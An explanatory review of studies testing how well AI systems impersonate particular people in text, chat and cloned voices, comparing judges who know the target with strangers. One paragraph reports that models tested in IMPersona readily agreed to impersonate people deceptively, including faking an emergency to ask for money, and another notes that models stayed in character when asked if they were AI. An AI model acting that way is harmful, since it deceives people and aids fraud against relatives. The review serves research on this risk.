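# Testing how well AI impersonates a specific person, with judges grouped by how well they know that person

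## What does it mean for a machine to pass as a particular person?

In a personal impersonation test, people decide whether messages, speech or chat replies come from a particular person or from something imitating that person. These tests descend from the Turing test and borrow most of its procedure, but for a machine to pass, people must take it for a specific person, such as Maria Keller, rather than just for a human. Whether they do will depend on how well they know her.

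The *target* is the real person, here Maria. The *impersonator* is the AI system or human that tries to pass as her. A *judge* is anyone who decides whether Maria is the writer, speaker or chat partner. A *familiarity group* is a set of judges who know her about equally well, such as strangers, colleagues or spouses. The *pass rate* is the share of trials in which judges take the impersonator for the target, or for a human if the researchers ask only whether it is human.

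### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a game for three players. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and asks them written questions to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator. The woman tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

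This criterion compares the machine with a human impersonator rather than with chance. If men fool the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine that also fools the interrogator in 30% has done as well as the men. Later experimenters have mostly dropped the human impersonator and counted how often the machine beats a real person who is being himself. They have also mostly dropped the woman. Turing restated the game a few pages later with a man in her place, and the usual modern version has the machine imitate a human of no specified kind. The machine does not imitate a particular person in either version.

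In the same paper, Turing predicted that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Readers often mistake this prediction for a pass mark. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) rightly separates it from the criterion, since a machine could fulfil the prediction while fooling people far less often than a human impersonator does.

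### Some human, and this human

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the baseline for the generic test. Each interrogator chatted side by side with one human and one AI system for up to five minutes, then decided which one was the human. The experiment ran once with 126 undergraduates and again with 158 paid online participants. GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games (69% among the undergraduates, 76% online). Without the persona, they picked it in 36%. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%, which is some evidence that they were not just guessing. In a later run with 15-minute conversations, GPT-5 with the same persona reached 59%.

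These numbers don't measure whether a machine can pass as a particular person. The introverted young person did not exist, so no interrogator could compare the chat with what that person had said last week. Jones and Bergen argue that a witness wins by matching the interrogator's idea of what humans are like, so a machine can be judged human more often than real people are. In a personal test, the judge compares the witness with their idea of Maria, which is much fuller for some judges than for others. Jones and Bergen note that Turing never specified how much the players should know about one another in advance.

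Their own data offer weak evidence that this matters. The undergraduates, who were judging fellow students, did somewhat better than the online participants, though most still chose GPT-4.5 over the fellow student. The researchers suggest that the undergraduates could draw on common ground, such as the latest slang and lunch spots on campus. But the undergraduates were also about eighteen years younger on average, asked more logic and mathematics questions, and were more accurate with almost every strategy they tried, so shared background may have had little to do with it.

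Passing as a member of a group is more specific than passing as some human, but less specific than passing as a particular person. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a Turing test in Finnish and expected Finnish judges to catch the machine, ChatGPT 5.2, more often than chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. This small sample is compatible with a moderate advantage for either the judges or the machine. The more useful finding is that judges who looked for a personal self, in the form of memories, tastes and routines, did better than those who relied on linguistic cues, above all colloquial Finnish. On a scale from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right), they scored 0.14, compared with −0.35 for judges who relied on linguistic cues. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that such a result reflects both the imitator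 and the judges, because passing depends on the imitator's fluency and on the judges' ability to find criteria that separate members from outsiders.

Knowing the target should help judges most with the cue of a personal self. If the machine tells an anecdote about a childhood holiday, the target's sister can judge whether it happened, while a stranger can judge only whether it sounds like something a person would remember.

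Anyone who believes they are chatting with Maria also believes they are chatting with a human, but an impersonator can seem human without seeming like Maria. A friend who imitates her badly, for example, fails in this way. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed the same imitations to a target's friends and to strangers, and wrote that "general human-likeness does not imply identity-specific fidelity".

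### Why the audience matters

Cameron Jones says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that they are talking to a human. That is sound advice about strangers, but a fraudster who writes to a grandmother as her grandson, in trouble and short of money, must convince someone who knows him. The relevant measure of her risk is the pass rate among people who know the grandson as well as she does. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found in *IMPersona* that every model they tested readily agreed to impersonate someone deceptively, including by making up an emergency to ask for money. The same issue arises when an assistant writes in its user's name for legitimate purposes. Wellyanto and colleagues imagine one that answers email as its user would, "with recipients none the wiser". The recipients might include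 a supplier who has never met the user, a colleague of ten years and the user's husband, and a reply that convinces the supplier may not convince the husband.

An average over judges who know the target to different degrees is misleading, because it depends on how many of each kind were recruited. Suppose an impersonator passes in 60% of trials with strangers and 10% with spouses. A tester who recruits nine strangers for every spouse will report a pass rate of 55%, while one who recruits equal numbers will report 35%. Neither figure is the chance that a stranger or a spouse will be fooled. Testers therefore need to report separate results for each familiarity group and, eventually, an *audience threshold*, the point at which a stated group can no longer tell impersonator from target by more than a margin agreed in advance.

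### Three formats and what guessing yields

In a one-partner test, the judge meets a single partner or text and answers "real" or "fake". If half the partners are genuine, a judge who guesses will get half the verdicts right, but that doesn't make a 50% pass rate the mark of a successful imitation. The pass rate, the share of imitations judged real, also depends on how trusting the judge is. A judge who calls everyone real produces a pass rate of 100%, and one who calls everyone fake produces 0%, without either noticing anything about the partners. The pass rate therefore has to be compared with the rate at which the same judges accept genuine partners or texts.

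In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants chatted with one partner for five minutes and judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time. That is above 50%, but thirteen points below the 67% rate at which they judged real humans human. Some researchers report accuracy instead, which makes this comparison slightly harder to see. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) describes a large online game whose players were right about human partners 73% of the time and about bots 60% of the time, so they judged bots human 40% of the time, compared with 73% for real humans.

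In a test with two candidates, the judge meets the target and the impersonator together and must pick the target. This is a *forced choice*, so guessing succeeds half the time. Jones and Bergen (2026) list reasons to prefer it. The interrogator can compare the machine directly with a real person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human, so cannot err by calling both real. A judge may still favour the left-hand window, so the target's position should vary at random.

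In this format, a pass rate well above 50% means that interrogators can tell the two witnesses apart but attach the wrong labels, as when they chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. Jones and Bergen concede that in one sense the model is then not indistinguishable from a person, but they reply that real people also differ in how human they seem. In a personal test, the same pattern would mean that the impersonator seems more like Maria than Maria does, as a caricature can. Such an impersonator would fool people, which may be all that a bank or a grandmother cares about, but it would not be an exact likeness.

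***k* candidates.** The judge picks the target from *k* candidates, or ranks them all, and random guessing puts the target first with probability 1/*k*. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment that placed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's own answer among four from GPT-3, an older language model, so chance was 20%. Guo and colleagues had judges rank one genuine reply and five simulated ones, so chance was about 17%. Scores from different formats are not directly comparable, because 40% correct is below chance with two candidates but twice chance with five. If all the imitations share a style, a judge who knows nothing about the target may find the genuine text because it is the odd one out.

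### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to account for trusting and suspicious judges in experiments where people report whether they saw a faint light or heard a faint tone. Applied to impersonation, the theory distinguishes four outcomes. If the partner is the target, answering "real" is a *hit* and answering "fake" is a *miss*. If the partner is the impersonator, answering "real" is a *false alarm* and answering "fake" is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate *H* is the share of genuine trials in which the judge answers "real", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of impersonator trials in which the judge does so. In the one-partner format, the pass rate is therefore the false-alarm rate, and a study that reports it alone leaves out the hit rate, which is also needed to account for how trusting the judges are.

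In this theory, each message gives the judge an impression of how much it resembles Maria. These impressions vary, and in the simple version of the theory, those from genuine messages and those from imitations form two bell curves of equal width. The judge sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "real" when the impression falls above it. As *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains, this criterion can change with the payoffs. A mother who dreads ignoring a child in trouble may set it low and a bank clerk may set it high, even if they are equally good at judging voices.

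*Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell target from impersonator at all. *Response bias* is the judge's general leaning towards "real" or "fake". *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the usual measure:

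c = −0.5 × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

A positive c is a leaning towards "no", in this case "fake", and a negative c a leaning towards "real".

An invented example shows why the pass rate alone is not enough. Maria's sister and Maria's neighbour each read 50 genuine messages from Maria and 50 imitations, one at a time. Both accept 20 of the imitations as genuine, so the pass rate is 40% for each judge. But the sister accepts 45 of the 50 genuine messages, and the neighbour accepts only 22.

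| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate (pass rate) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister | 90% | 40% | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Neighbour | 44% | 40% | −0.15 − (−0.25) = 0.10 | 0.20 |

The sister can tell the difference quite well but accepts many imitations because she is inclined to believe. The neighbour is slightly inclined to doubt and can hardly tell the difference. The gap in their ability is clearer when they have to choose between two candidates. On the same assumptions, a judge then picks the target with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a z value to a proportion and the √2 accounts for the judge comparing two varying impressions instead of one. The sister should be right about 86% of the time and the neighbour about 53%.

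The formula gives a d′ of about 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA when applied to the 2024 figures above. Both values are based on pooled responses from many participants, whose criteria surely differed, and such pooling tends to make d′ too low.

A judge can also be so biased toward one answer that it shows almost no sensitivity. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine AI models on classifying spoken dialogues as human or machine. One of them, Baichuan-Audio, was right about 82% of the dialogues between two humans but only 15% of those between a human and a machine, because it called most dialogues of both kinds human. Its d′ works out at about −0.1, which is practically zero. Human judges were right 70% and 84% of the time on the same two classes, which gives a d′ of about 1.5.

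The judges who matter most here may make no errors, which creates a practical problem in calculating d′. A husband who never errs has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, and z is infinite for both. *Mistaking imagination for reality* describes the usual fix, which is to add half a count to the empty cell. He then gets a d′ of about 3.3 with 10 genuine and 10 false messages, and about 4.5 with 40 of each. The difference comes entirely from how many messages he read.

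## What have text tests found with strangers, friends and specialists as judges?

At least five studies have asked people to tell a particular person's words from a written imitation. Strangers and members of the public mostly failed, and in two studies they preferred the imitation. Friends and specialists usually did better but still made many mistakes, and the judges closest to that person weren't reliably the most accurate.

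### Strangers and the general public

The most direct evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who used both friends of the target and strangers as judges. The target was a volunteer who had shared about ten years of private messages. The researchers asked the volunteer 60 questions, half of them small talk ("What news did you see recently?") and half about lasting opinions and preferences. Five AI systems that drew on the messages answered the same questions. Five strangers, who knew the volunteer only from a short profile covering work, education and demographic details, then ranked the six replies to a question by how plausibly they came from the volunteer.

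The strangers preferred one system's replies to the volunteer's own. A preference this strong would almost never arise if they had been choosing at random (p ≈ 0.00000005). But that calculation treats every ranking as independent evidence, and the rankings came from only five people, so another five strangers might not share the preference.

Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, ran a much larger test with public figures as targets. They took 520 answers that 112 panellists had given on *Question Time*, a BBC television programme in which politicians and other well-known people take questions from an audience. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then answered each question in the panellist's place, with only the opening paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article to go on. (404 Media's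 *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* reports that the team also trained the model on the programme, but the paper describes only this prompting.)

In June 2024, a representative sample of 948 British adults rated the answers on five-point scales, including one for authenticity, or how likely the named speaker was to have really said this. The judges did not know that an AI had written any of the answers, and they rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers.

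*Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by their standard deviation. (The related measure d′ describes how well a judge sorts real from fake.) Judges rated the imitations more authentic than the real answers, with a gap of 0.66 when they saw one answer at a time. Seeing the real answer and the imitation side by side reduced the gap to 0.22.

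To check whether the judges were simply calling everything authentic, the researchers attached some of the real answers to the wrong panellist. Judges rated these as less authentic than the same answers under the right name (*d* = 0.46), so the name affected their ratings. However, judges in this part of the study could also see the named speaker's biography, so they may have noticed a clash with that rather than with anything they remembered about the speaker.

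The third group of strangers tried to tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from a model's. In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on most of Dennett's published work. They then asked Dennett and the model ten questions on topics such as free will and consciousness. They used the five-answer test from the previous section, in which guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The 98 online participants, 83% of whom had never heard of Dennett, picked his answer 24% of the time, which isn't significantly better than guessing.

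The researchers asked this group to pick the answer by the "actual human philosopher" without naming Dennett. So the 24% measures whether people can tell a philosopher from a machine, and most of these participants had no way to judge whether an answer was like Dennett's.

### Friends and specialists

Guo and colleagues also recruited seven friends who had known their volunteer for at least three years and were not immediate relatives. The friends ranked the volunteer's own replies first more often than any imitation's. The difference from the best imitation was unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.006), though the same caution applies about counting rankings from a handful of people.

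Friends and strangers also disagreed about which imitations were good. Friends preferred the systems whose underlying model the researchers had *fine-tuned* (trained further) on the volunteer's messages. They gave the lowest rankings to the systems that only looked up old messages before replying, including the one that strangers had found most convincing and had preferred to the real person.

For the Dennett study, Schwitzgebel and colleagues recruited 25 experts on his work, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of it. The researchers predicted that the experts would pick out Dennett's answer at least 80% of the time, but the experts did so 51% of the time. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog who took the same test scored 48%, and the researchers did not detect a difference between the groups.

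These groups overlapped in what they knew. Among the blog readers, 45% had a PhD in philosophy and 18% had also read more than a thousand pages of Dennett, so the comparison is partly between two sets of specialists. The experts may still have been better at judging what Dennett would say. They rated his real answers 1.39 points above the model's on a five-point scale of how Dennett-like each answer was, while the blog readers rated them 0.95 points above. Based on the published standard deviations, a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

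Judging a live conversation is a different task, since the judge can ask questions. Shi and colleagues recruited 114 people who knew at least one of 12 targets. Each judge chatted for three minutes with a partner who was either the target or an AI system imitating the target, then rated the partner from "definitely AI" to "definitely human". The judges knew what the study was about and learned the truth after each chat. These were the pass rates for the main systems:

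| Partner | Chats | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 93 | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 90 | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 96 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 94 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on all usable messages | 108 | 44% |
| The real person | 285 | 71% |

All five systems could also look up memories the researchers had drawn from the target's past messages. The best was a small model from Meta that anyone can download and train. It did much better than larger commercial models that had only a sample of the target's messages to copy.

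The last row shows that judges mistook someone they knew for a machine in almost three chats out of ten. Using the rate at which they correctly recognised real people as the hit rate, d′ is about 0.7 for the best system, 1.2 for Claude and 2.1 for GPT-4o. So acquaintances could still tell the best imitation from the real person, but much less well than the 44% would suggest if they had always recognised their friends.

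Wellyanto and colleagues tested how well humans can imitate a specific person, which the other four studies did not. They recruited ten groups of three people who knew each other well. In each round, one member questioned the other two in a shared chat room for up to ten minutes. One of the two answered as themselves, and the other imitated that person. The conversation had to stay on a set scenario, such as getting a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper. Everyone played each role once. The interrogators identified the real person in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57% (95% confidence interval 39% to 73%), which is compatible with guessing. Interrogators who chose wrongly still reported 72% confidence on average, compared with 86% for those who chose correctly.

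The researchers then built an AI impersonator of the paper's lead author from ten years of his messages, a short autobiography and a personality questionnaire. Twenty of his friends played against it without knowing an AI was involved. In ten rounds, a friend and the AI both tried to imitate the author, and the interrogator took the AI for the author 7 times. In another twenty rounds, the author played against the AI, and the interrogator chose the author 13 times.

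The researchers treat the ranking these figures suggest, with the author ahead of the AI and the AI ahead of his friends, as a hypothesis. Guessing would produce results at least this lopsided about a third of the time in the first comparison (p = 0.34) and a quarter of the time in the second (p = 0.26). The ranking also warrants caution because the author was answering two chats at once in his own rounds, and his friends had already read the AI's messages in an earlier round.

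This study allows a rough version of Turing's original comparison between a machine and human impersonators. Human impersonators beat the real person in 13 of 30 rounds (43%), and the AI did so in 7 of 20 (35%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be noise, and the two sets of rounds involved different people. But the human figure shows that friends can't be expected to judge perfectly, even when no AI is involved.

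### Did closer judges do better?

Judges who knew the target did clearly better than judges who didn't in the two studies that compared them. But there is only poor evidence that judges do steadily better the closer they are to the target.

Shi and colleagues asked judges how close they were to the target, on a scale from strangers to close family, and how often they and the target texted each other. Texting frequency and experience with AI chat assistants predicted the judges' accuracy, but closeness did not. Even friends and siblings struggled if they rarely texted the target.

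This makes sense if knowing how the target writes is what helps. A brother who sees Maria every Sunday may know her well without knowing how she types. AI experience mattered for a different reason. Shi and colleagues asked whether the partner was human or AI, so a judge who recognised a chatbot's habits could answer correctly without knowing the target. Closeness might have helped more if the question had been about the partner's identity. The system judges were talking to predicted their accuracy better than closeness or any other factor.

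Wellyanto and colleagues had each pair of participants rate the emotional intensity of their relationship. In the all-human games, the three closest groups had the three most extreme results. One group got all three rounds wrong, and the other two got all three right. The researchers suggest that closeness helps both the judge and the impersonator. An impersonator who is a close friend knows the same jokes as the judge.

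They therefore also compared the impersonator's closeness to the target with the interrogator's. Interrogators tended to do worse when the impersonator was the closer of the two, as one would expect, but the correlation was weak (−0.27) and could be zero. The interrogator's closeness to the target also didn't predict their choices in rounds with an AI impersonator, which has no friendship with the target that could affect the result. With only ten and twenty games, the study could have missed a real effect.

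For public figures, familiarity means having seen someone on television or in the news. When Herbold and colleagues looked only at ratings from judges who said they were familiar with the speaker, the pattern looked almost the same as for everyone else, though the difference between real and imitated answers was no longer significant. The test was too weak to show that familiarity does not help, because in this smaller group it also failed to detect the difference between the right speaker and a random one, which they had found in the full sample. The group also included people who were only "somewhat familiar" with the speaker.

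Knowing a target's views can even mislead a judge. One question in the Dennett study asked whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have any, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only 5 of the 25 experts chose this answer, while 11 chose one from GPT-3 that said some robots might already have beliefs. Schwitzgebel and colleagues point out that Dennett's early work could be read as generous about attributing beliefs to machines, and Dennett later wished he had added a sentence on this. Online participants did better than the experts, with 18 of the 47 who saw the question choosing the right answer. This was one question out of ten, but the problem is general, because experts compare an answer with what the target usually says, and people sometimes say something else.

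None of the five studies had a separate group of spouses, so there is no pass rate for them. Guo and colleagues excluded immediate relatives, and Wellyanto and colleagues recruited friends and coworkers. Shi and colleagues included some close family, but the pass rates above combine them with the other judges.

| Study | Model | Judges | Main result | Did familiarity predict success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
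| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | GPT-3 (2020) | 25 experts, 302 blog readers, 98 online participants | 51%, 48% and 24% correct; chance 20% | Yes between readers of philosophy and strangers; not detectably between experts and blog readers |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (2024) was best | 114 acquaintances of 12 targets | AI passed in 44% of chats, real person in 71% | Texting frequency did; closeness did not |
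| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 7 friends and 5 strangers, one target | Friends favoured the real replies; strangers favoured an imitation | Yes between friends and strangers |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 30 people in groups of friends; 20 friends of one target | Real person found in 17 of 30 rounds against a human and 13 of 20 against the AI | Not detectably |
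| Herbold and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 948 British adults, 112 targets | Imitations rated more authentic than real answers | Not detectably, in a weak test |

The percentages in the table come from different tasks, but sensitivity (d′) allows a rough comparison of three of the studies. In the Dennett test, a judge succeeds when the genuine answer makes a stronger impression than all four imitations. Under the simple theory's assumptions, 51% correct implies a d′ of about 1.0, and the blog readers' 48% implies almost the same. The online participants' 24% implies about 0.2. The researchers had expected 80% from experts, which would have required a d′ of about 2.

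The equivalent for acquaintances facing Shi and colleagues' best system is about 0.7, and the 13 correct choices out of 20 against the AI author give about 0.5. The three tests are too different for these falling values to establish a decline as models improve, and the last value could be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.3.

### What the judges noticed

Two of the studies systematically collected the judges' reasons. In the all-human games of Wellyanto and colleagues, players most often talked about word choice, habits such as typos and emojis, and how diligent or outgoing the person seemed. They rarely mentioned values or the speed of replies. The researchers did not check which of these cues led to correct answers.

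Writing style seems to have misled the judges in some rounds. Five of the seven interrogators who chose the AI over the author said they had relied on it. Others caught the AI because it overdid the style. One friend complained about too many emojis, and another noticed the greeting "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. A third knew that the author says "let's gooooo" at the end of a conversation, not near the start. Someone who had read only a few of his messages might know the phrase but not when he uses it.

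Shi and colleagues found that prompted and fine-tuned models showed different signs of being AI. The prompted models, especially GPT-4o and o1, sounded too polished and enthusiastic. The fine-tuned models sounded more like the target but sometimes changed the subject or reversed an opinion mid-conversation.

Herbold and colleagues found that even large differences in style did not affect the public's authenticity ratings. The real *Question Time* panellists said things like "I think" far more often than GPT-4 Turbo, which used a wider vocabulary and repeated more of the words in the question. Judges considered about half of the imitations different in meaning from the real answer, but in the preprint's analysis, how closely an imitation matched what the panellist had really said was barely related to how authentic it seemed. These judges were apparently considering whether someone like the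 panellist might say something similar, and the Wikipedia paragraph gave the model enough information to write plausible answers.

Friends can check answers against what they know about the person. One interrogator recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party together. The AI was given the same conversation but did not respond to the reference. In another round, the AI brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum, and the friend wondered whether the author had ever been to New York. These exchanges fit the Finnish result in the previous section, where judges who looked for a personal self did better than those who focused on the language. But Wellyanto and colleagues had warned players in the all-human games that they could lose the prize for asking personal questions unrelated to the scenario, so these tests limited how much friends could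 use what they knew.

Shi and colleagues can say a little more, because they gave half of their conversation topics a personal slant, such as a favourite holiday, and left the rest general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. On a seven-point scale of how human the partner seemed, these were the average ratings for the target and for the fine-tuned model with and without access to memories:

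| Partner | Personal topics | General topics |
|---|---|---|
| The real person | 5.05 | 4.39 |
| Fine-tuned model with memories | 4.17 | 3.19 |
| Fine-tuned model without memories | 3.50 | 3.48 |

Real people seemed more human when they talked about their own lives. Without memories, the model seemed no more human on personal topics and fell 1.55 points behind the target. With memories, it was 0.88 points behind, a smaller gap than on general topics. If this pattern is real, personal questions work better against an impersonator that has little information about the target than against one that has been given the target's messages. The uncertainty on several of these averages is about 0.3 points, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

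Questions about the present worked better. Judges who asked about the recent Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the target was at that moment, consistently caught the AI. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character. Shi and colleagues say the questions about the present worked because their models knew nothing that happened after their training ended. A system that can search the web could look up the halftime show, but it would still have to find out where the target was.

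Friends can also notice when an expected reaction is missing. One of the author's friends called him incompetent to see what would happen, and became suspicious when the AI didn't react, because the real author would have pushed back. The AI's instructions to stay on topic may have made it too agreeable, so the prompt could be at fault rather than the model. Friends also noticed that the AI repeated itself and answered several messages at once in a sort of summary. Even so, when the researchers asked all twenty friends at the end whether any player might have been an AI, only six said they had suspected it. None of the six mentioned the speed of the replies.

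Some cues had little to do with knowing the target well. The experts in the Dennett study did best on two questions about other philosophers, David Chalmers (80% correct) and Jerry Fodor (76%). Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model mostly used their surnames. Without these two questions, the experts' score falls from 51% to 44% and the blog readers' from 48% to 43%.

The experts' knowledge of Dennett showed more clearly in the answers they rejected. One of GPT-3's replies compared treating a dog badly with treating a stone badly. Another called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". Experts gave both an average of 1.2 out of 5 for resemblance to Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked the online participants only whether a real philosopher might say such things, and these participants gave the first reply 2.2 and the second 3.6. The reply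 about consciousness sounded like philosophy to them, and they couldn't have known that it was unlike Dennett.

### How old are the models?

By October 2026, every model in these studies was at least a year and a half old, and most were more than two years old. The newest was the December 2024 version of o1, which Shi and colleagues tested. GPT-3 was about six years old, GPT-4 Turbo about three, and the other main models about two. Two of the systems that did best with friends ran on models with seven or eight billion parameters, which were small even when the researchers chose them. None of the five studies used GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, which Jones and Bergen found convincing in the generic Turing test.

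The pass rates may well all be higher with today's models, but the results from Shi and colleagues are a reason not to assume so. The newest model they tested, o1, had the second-lowest pass rate, while a much smaller model did best after training on the target's messages. A model that is good at mathematics or programming is not necessarily good at imitating a specific person.

Access to the target's messages has changed at least as much as the models have. Wellyanto and colleagues had to collect, clean and index messages from six platforms to build their impersonator. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read, search and send a user's Apple Messages. An ordinary assistant can now read some of the material that a research team once had to assemble, but that doesn't mean it can imitate the person who wrote it well.

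The older results are also hard to update with a newer model. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed their processed messages when the study ended, as their privacy rules required, and Google has retired the version of Gemini they used. The author's friends now know about the AI, so a new test would need new judges, and a person has a limited number of close friends.

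## What do tests with cloned voices and generated faces add?

People can recognise a partner's voice from a half-second "um", but there is little evidence that this skill helps them detect a clone. A *voice clone* is AI-generated speech in a particular person's voice, usually made from written text and a short recording of that person. Voice researchers have compared familiar and unfamiliar judges more directly than text researchers have, but most of their detection tests used celebrities, whom listeners know only from broadcasts and recordings.

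### Friends and strangers hear the same clone differently

Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025), in *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, recorded pairs of adults who knew each other and cloned their voices. Forty-seven of these people listened to recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's, and rated how trustworthy, attractive, competent and dominant each sounded. Another 47 people, who did not know the speakers, rated the same voices.

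People who knew the speakers rated the clones as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about the same. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher than the recordings. The more a clone sounded like the real person, the higher people who knew the speaker rated it on all four traits. These listeners generally preferred their friend's voice to their own.

The strangers liked the same clones that the friends rated low, so the low ratings cannot just mean that the clones were bad. The explanation must lie in the listeners, and the obvious difference is that one group knew the speakers. This is a *matched-control design*, in which researchers recruit one judge who does not know the target for each judge who does, and give both the same material.

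The two groups may still differ in other ways. Friends often share the target's age, region and accent, and accent alone can affect the result. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners in the UK rated British voices as more real than American ones, perhaps because they were used to the accent. The controls should therefore be as similar to the friends as possible in everything except knowing the target.

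Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning systems make accents and speaking styles more alike, which brings them closer to what listeners prefer. A friend may notice that something is missing from a voice that a stranger simply finds pleasant. Guo and colleagues found something similar in text, where strangers preferred an imitation to the volunteer's own replies and friends did not. However, Rosi and colleagues measured impressions of the speaker, so their study has no pass rate. Someone could find a clone slightly less trustworthy than usual and still believe it was their friend.

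### How often do clones fool strangers?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested whether 300 people could tell the real voices of 220 Americans from clones made with a commercial tool from ElevenLabs. Participants heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 67% of the real clips and 61% of the clones, which gives a pass rate of 39% and a d′ of about 0.7.

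Another 304 people, who weren't told that some voices might be AI-generated, heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. The median listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs of real people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just agreeing with everything.

Lavan and colleagues found that strangers could hardly detect clones. Their 50 listeners judged 40 real voices and 40 clones, each clone made from about four minutes of speech. Listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and the real voices human 62% of the time. The average d′ was 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. When they repeated the test with 50 new listeners and added some generic AI voices, the figures were 70% and 72%, and d′ was 0.13.

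Differences between the clips may explain why Barrington's listeners did better than Lavan's. Lavan and colleagues used short scripted sentences and removed breaths and background noise from both the clones and the recordings. Barrington and colleagues included spontaneous speech and found that longer and unscripted clips were easier to judge.

Both studies used clones that are now at least about two years old, but strangers still detect synthetic speech poorly in newer work. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 people marked the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic. They detected fully synthetic speech less often than chance, and were overconfident.

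ValidSoft's *AI Voices Are Getting Better* (2026) describes a much larger study, with 1,768 participants, by Müller and Choong of the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC. It reports that accuracy on fake voices hardly changed between 2021 and 2026, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. ValidSoft sells voice security, so its summary needs some caution. If the figures are right, d′ fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, mostly because people now mistake real voices for fakes more often.

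### Why a partner should do better

In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan tested how well people recognize their partner's voice. They recruited 16 couples who had been together for more than five years on average and spoke to each other for about 35 hours a week. They recorded each couple solving a spot-the-difference puzzle from separate rooms and extracted sounds such as "um" and "mm". Participants then heard these sounds, along with similar ones from two other people, and had to say who was speaking.

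Listeners recognised their partner's voice 91% of the time, and a voice they had learned a few minutes earlier 64% of the time. Guessing would have given 33%.

The researchers gave the same test to matched controls to check that the partners' voices weren't simply distinctive. Each control learned one of the partners' voices, under the name "Beth" or "Ben", in a session of five to ten minutes. They then recognised the voice 83% of the time in ordinary speech but only 63% of the time from an "um", about as often as they recognised the other voice they had learned. So the 91% came from knowing the partner rather than from anything unusual about the sounds.

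The researchers also altered recorded sentences to make the speaker sound higher or lower and physically smaller or larger. Listeners scored 99% on unaltered sentences in their partner's voice, and their scores fell with every step of alteration, to as low as 59%. Scores for the newly learned voice changed much less. Kanber and colleagues point out that this is partly because those scores were lower to begin with, but they still conclude that people have finely tuned memories of the voices they know best. A spouse with such a memory should notice when a clone is slightly off.

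However, these tests measured whether people know whose voice they are hearing, and a good clone preserves much of what makes a voice recognisable. Even the listeners in Barrington's study who didn't know the speakers usually matched a clone to the right person. A woman who hears a clone of her husband can correctly recognise his voice and still be wrong that he is speaking. To detect the clone, she has to notice something the system got wrong. Kanber and colleagues did not test whether listeners can do this, because they used no clones.

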